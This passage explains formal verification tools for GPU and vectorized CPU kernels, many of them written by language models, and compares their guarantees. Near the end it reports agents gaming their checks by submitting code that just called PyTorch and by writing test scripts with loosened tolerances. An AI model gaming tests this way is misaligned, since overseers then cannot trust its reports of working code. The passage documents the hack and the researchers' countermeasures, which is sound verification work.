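Equivalent programs always pass. For programs that are not equivalent, the guarantee is weaker than the Schwartz–Zippel bound because it depends on k, the number of exponential terms in the expanded difference between the two programs. A single test may miss the difference with probability up to roughly 1 − 1/k. With ten terms, running about 140 tests lowers the bound to one in a million.

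Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) object in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that this kind of test is not provably sound. Mirage's theorem bounds the chance of error in modular arithmetic, but agreement there doesn't prove agreement over the real numbers. For instance, 7x and 0 are equal modulo 7. Such a coincidence is unlikely with large primes, so the objection matters more when a proof is required than when a strong test is enough.

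A more practical limitation is that *Mirage* tests a graph of operations before choosing the memory layout and the places where threads must wait for each other. The test would miss a mistake in those later steps, such as a missing barrier.

### Why branches, maxima and rounding break the guarantee

Suppose a kernel is correct unless its first input is 12,345. The difference between its output and a correct kernel's is then zero for all but one of the p possible values of that input. A polynomial with that many zeros has degree at least p − 1, so the lemma guarantees only that the chance of missing the fault is at most (p − 1)/p, which is too close to 1 to be useful.

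Maxima cause a different problem, because modular arithmetic has no consistent order. Modulo 7, adding 1 to 6 gives 0, so the "largest" number plus one is the "smallest". Tests that use modular arithmetic therefore can't evaluate a ReLU, which takes the maximum of its input and zero. Random tests over ordinary numbers can, but they lose the guarantee, which depends on two different polynomials in one variable agreeing at only a limited number of points. ReLU and a plain copy of the input are different functions that agree on every positive number.

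The guarantee doesn't hold for floating-point programs because rounding keeps them from computing exact polynomials, so a mismatch no longer proves a fault. Testing the exact version avoids this problem but can't detect rounding or overflow errors. The two sigmoid formulas would both pass, although one returns an undefined result at x = 100 in fp32.

### Deriving formulas from compiled GPU code

Driscoll and colleagues' tool, Volta, reads finished kernels in PTX, the lowest-level GPU language that NVIDIA documents, so it works whether a person, a compiler or a language model wrote the source. It executes the kernel with symbols instead of numbers as inputs, so each output becomes a formula in those symbols.

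Softmax shows how this works. A simple kernel for four numbers gives the formula e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + e^x₃ + e^x₄) for its first output. FlashAttention's version reads the numbers one at a time and subtracts the largest seen so far. Whenever a new maximum appears, it rescales the running total. If the successive maxima are M₁, M₂ and M₃, the first number contributes

e^(x₁ − M₁) × e^(M₁ − M₂) × e^(M₂ − M₃) = e^(x₁ − M₃)

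to the total. Every other term also ends up with the factor e^(−M₃), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the two kernels have the same formula.

The comparison relies on a theorem about sums of the form p₁e^h₁ + p₂e^h₂ + …, where each p and h is a polynomial and no two h's differ only by a constant. Such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. The proof divides the sum by its fastest-growing exponential. The other terms then vanish as x grows, so the remaining polynomial must be zero, and the same step is repeated on the terms that are left. Volta can therefore expand both formulas, collect matching terms and compare their coefficients.

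Volta also has to deal with thread timing. It runs the threads in one order and detects any data race by recording which threads have read or written each memory cell since they last synchronized. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if there are no races, every other order produces the same formulas. They checked the central step of this proof in Agda, a proof assistant.

Volta requires that a kernel's thread count, array sizes, branch outcomes and memory addresses not depend on the input values, which excludes sorting and top-k selection. It also can't handle square roots or asynchronous copies, in which a thread continues while data is still moving. For the kernels it accepts, Volta is sound and complete over the real numbers: equal formulas guarantee equal outputs, and different formulas mean that the kernels' outputs differ on some real input. The completeness proof doesn't cover nested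 exponentials.

Driscoll and colleagues used Volta to verify a convolution kernel that a language model had optimized over 13 rounds and that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. The verification took about 46 seconds. They also verified three matrix-multiplication kernels written by Claude Code, and versions of FlashAttention on which Z3, a general-purpose solver, returned no answer. Volta rejected three of seven kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they rely on the threads of a warp running in lockstep.

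In these experiments, Volta compared only the first block of threads in each kernel. If a kernel handles the edge of an array differently in its last block, the proof can miss a fault there. Volta also ignores conversions between number formats, so a kernel that stores its results in fp16 gets the same formula as one that keeps them in fp32. Volta therefore can't detect the switch to fp16, which KernelBench's check also usually misses.

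### Proofs for production kernels

Vu and Tan's tool, Racer, also derives formulas from PTX but runs every block and can follow a computation through several kernels. They applied it to 2,408 production kernels:

| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent for at least one setup, with no sign of a bug | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug | 197 | 8.2% |
| Outside what the tool supports | 499 | 20.7% |
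| Ran out of time | 14 | 0.6% |

The 82 bugs came from this work. Of these, 76 were new, and maintainers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of those by the time of the paper.

A bug in a normalization kernel from the FlagGems library shows why exact formulas help. The kernel stores 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant. To recover v, it should square the stored value, invert it and subtract ε. It adds ε instead, so the result is too large by 2ε. If ε is 0.00001, the error is 0.00002, which an ordinary tolerance hides, but comparing the formulas v and v + 2ε reveals it.

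Volta found only 9 of the 82 bugs, mostly because 41 cases used instructions it doesn't support. The comparison favors Racer, since the set contains only bugs found in the study of Racer. Even so, Racer gave no verdict in six cases, and the researchers found the mistake by reading the code and the formulas.

Neither proof covers all array sizes. Racer's verdict applies to one shape and one arrangement of threads, so a kernel in the first row of the table may still fail at another size.

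*SentryWard* extends such proofs to kernels in which some warps load data while others calculate. These kernels use barriers that count the bytes still to arrive. If a kernel registers two loads separately, the first may finish before the kernel has registered the second. The count then reaches zero early, and the calculation starts on incomplete data. SentryWard runs the kernel once to find the intended order and then proves that no other schedule can violate that order.

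It verified 105 of 189 kernel setups and flagged 64 for possible problems. Some of these flags led to fixes in widely used libraries such as CUTLASS and vLLM. Successful proofs took a median of 14.9 seconds.

The tool can also make kernels faster by identifying unnecessary synchronization. Its developers removed 37.7% of the synchronization points executed by 95 kernels and reduced running times by up to 15%. Testing alone would be a poor basis for removing synchronization points because it easily misses races.

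A more flexible approach is to build a mathematical model of PTX and write a separate proof for each kernel. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) does this in the proof assistant Lean. Its model allows branches that depend on the data, which Volta and SentryWard exclude. The paper includes correctness proofs for a simple matrix multiplication, a simple FlashAttention and a three-kernel pipeline for a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token to only some of its parts.

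### Vectorized loops that had passed their tests

Formal checking has also exposed wrong code in AI-optimized CPU programs. *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) used a language model to vectorize 149 benchmark loops, rewriting them so that one instruction processes several array elements. The first check ran the original and new versions and compared checksums of their results. The loops that passed then went to Alive2, a tool that compares two versions of a program in a compiler's internal language and uses a solver to search for an input on which the new version behaves incorrectly.

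| Result | Loops |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 24 |
| Passed the tests, but formal checking showed them wrong | 37 |
| Passed the tests and proved correct | 57 |
| Passed the tests, no verdict | 31 |

So at least 30% of the loops that passed the tests were wrong, or 54% if all the undecided ones were wrong too. The code came from a 2024 model, and current models may do much better. The result is still strong evidence that the checksum test was weak, because all 37 failures are definite.

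The 57 proofs are less definite because Alive2 unrolls each loop a limited number of times and could miss a fault that appears only in a later iteration.

### Writing the code and the proof together

A language model can write the proof as well as the kernel, as an alternative to using a fully automatic checker. *ProofWright* (2025) describes agents that annotate CUDA kernels with conditions for the VerCors verifier to check. According to Martínez and Sorensen, the system proved 74% of the kernels in KernelBench's Level 1 free of memory errors and data races, but only 14% equivalent to the PyTorch code. Vu and Tan add that those equivalence proofs cover only some operations that handle each element separately.

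The gap between 74% and 14% matters because a safe kernel can still be wrong. For example, a softmax that returns only zeros can be free of races and memory errors.

Martínez and Sorensen presented 100 verified Level 1 kernels in June 2026. Their agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the kernels in Kuiper, a language whose programs contain their own proofs. A verifier checks each program before Kuiper translates it into CUDA.

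In Kuiper's simple matrix multiplication, every thread has permission to read both input matrices but owns only one output cell. A thread may write only to a cell it owns, and two threads can't own the same cell, so they can't race to write it. For the value itself, the programmer states a loop invariant, a fact that must hold before and after every step:

after l steps, the total = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₗbₗ

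The verifier checks that this holds at the start, when the total is zero, and that each step preserves it. When the loop ends after k steps, the total must be the sum of all k products. The argument works for any k and any matrix values, so one proof can cover many sizes.

The agents first wrote a kernel that passed KernelBench's tests and only then worked on the full proof, because proving takes much more effort. When a proof failed, the verifier's message identified the step that didn't follow, which was more useful to the agent than a wrong output. Shared components also saved effort, so once the agents had verified mean squared error, three other loss functions took about 60 lines each.

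Early in the project, the agents also tried to cheat by submitting programs that simply called PyTorch and by writing their own test scripts with loosened tolerances. The researchers banned both. They also scanned every program for commands such as `admit`, which makes the verifier accept a step without proof, and reviewed the specifications themselves.

### What "verified" means for the 100 kernels

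Martínez and Sorensen count 14 of their 100 specifications as exact and the rest as approximate, but their appendix marks 22 as exact. The count of 14 probably leaves out the eight that are activation functions such as sigmoid, tanh and GELU, which need exponentials or similar functions. The other 14 use only simple arithmetic or comparisons.

The specifications in the 86 approximate proofs put no limit on rounding error. A kernel that skips a term can't satisfy such a specification, since a missing term isn't a rounding error. But both the plain sum that failed KernelBench's matrix-vector test and the more accurate Kahan sum satisfy it. An fp16 version of the plain sum would probably satisfy it too, although its total can stop growing while terms are still being added. A user who cares about accuracy still needs a numerical test or a separate error bound.

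The proofs are also not quite complete. The verifier has not checked some technical steps, about which parts of the GPU can see which data, because proving them by hand would be too tedious. This is still a much smaller gap than having no proof.

Most of the kernels are slower than hand-tuned CUDA. Other Kuiper matrix multiplications have come close to the speed of NVIDIA's library, so the language doesn't prevent fast code. But the 100 kernels don't show that agents can write a proof for a kernel fast enough to replace PyTorch's. Volta has verified faster kernels, though with a narrower guarantee.

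| Tool | Shapes covered | Data races | Input values covered | Rounding error | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mirage* | One at a time | Not checked | All, with a small chance of error | Ignored | Searches for fast programs |
| Volta, by Driscoll and colleagues | One at a time, first block only | Checked | All real numbers | Ignored | Accepts finished fast kernels |
| Racer, by Vu and Tan | One at a time, all blocks | Checked | All real numbers | Ignored | Accepts finished fast kernels |
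| *SentryWard* | One at a time | Checked, including asynchronous operations | All real numbers | Ignored | Can remove unneeded synchronization |
| Kuiper, used by Martínez and Sorensen | Often many at once | Ruled out by the language | All | Exact for 14 tasks, unlimited for 86 | Mostly below hand-tuned code |

### Proving that the bits match

Most of these proofs ignore rounding. Yang and colleagues built a checker that accounts fully for it by deciding whether two compiled kernels return identical bits. For each output, the checker reconstructs a tree showing how the kernel groups the numbers it adds. Swapping the two numbers in a single addition doesn't change the result, so (a + b) + (c + d) and (d + c) + (b + a) have equivalent trees. ((a + b) + c) + d has a different tree because it rounds different partial sums.

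If the checker reports that two kernels match, they return the same bits on every input. But it can miss a match, because kernels with different trees may still return the same bits on every input. It grouped the configurations correctly for matrix multiplications and kernels fused by PyTorch's compiler. For reductions and normalizations, it produced up to 2.5 times as many groups as necessary.

This makes the checker useful for autotuning. Some settings, such as how early a kernel loads its data, don't change the order of addition. The autotuner can use the checker to find which configurations give the same bits, then search for the fastest among them. The developers also changed Triton's compiler to add numbers in a fixed, balanced order, and 19 of 27 kernels stayed within 10% of their speed without that restriction.

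Unlike the algebraic guarantee, the bitwise one rules out any numerical difference between two kernels, but it doesn't show that either is correct. A kernel that matched the faulty cuBLAS routine exactly would drop the same eight products. A bitwise check would also reject almost all the useful reorderings of a sum that the algebraic proofs accept.

For tensor cores, the proof depends on an assumption about hardware that NVIDIA doesn't fully document. Yang and colleagues assume that one instruction adds a fixed number of products exactly, then adds the running total and rounds once. All their measurements agree with this, but measurements can't prove it for every input.

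### The remaining trust

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification omits a requirement, such as leaving the input array unchanged, a verified kernel can violate that requirement. If the specification copies a mistake in the PyTorch reference, the verified kernel will have the same mistake. Someone still has to read the specification, but it is usually much shorter than the kernel, and many kernels can share it.

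The verifier may also have bugs. Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that solvers and proof checkers have accepted false statements. They argue that this risk is easier to manage than the weaknesses of separate tests, because every kernel relies on the same verifier and many people examine it.

The CPU program that launches a kernel also needs checking. A tool that reads only GPU code could miss GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut if the CPU program returned the input without launching a kernel. Martínez and Sorensen kept their CPU program very simple and reviewed it by hand.

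NVIDIA's own software translates PTX into machine instructions, and a bug there could make those instructions wrong even if the proof about the PTX is correct. Yang and colleagues note that this step may reorder additions and that a driver update can change the resulting bits. *SentryWard* also assumes that when one thread writes to memory, all the others can see the new value immediately. Real GPUs don't guarantee this without instructions called fences, and SentryWard doesn't check whether a kernel has the fences it needs.
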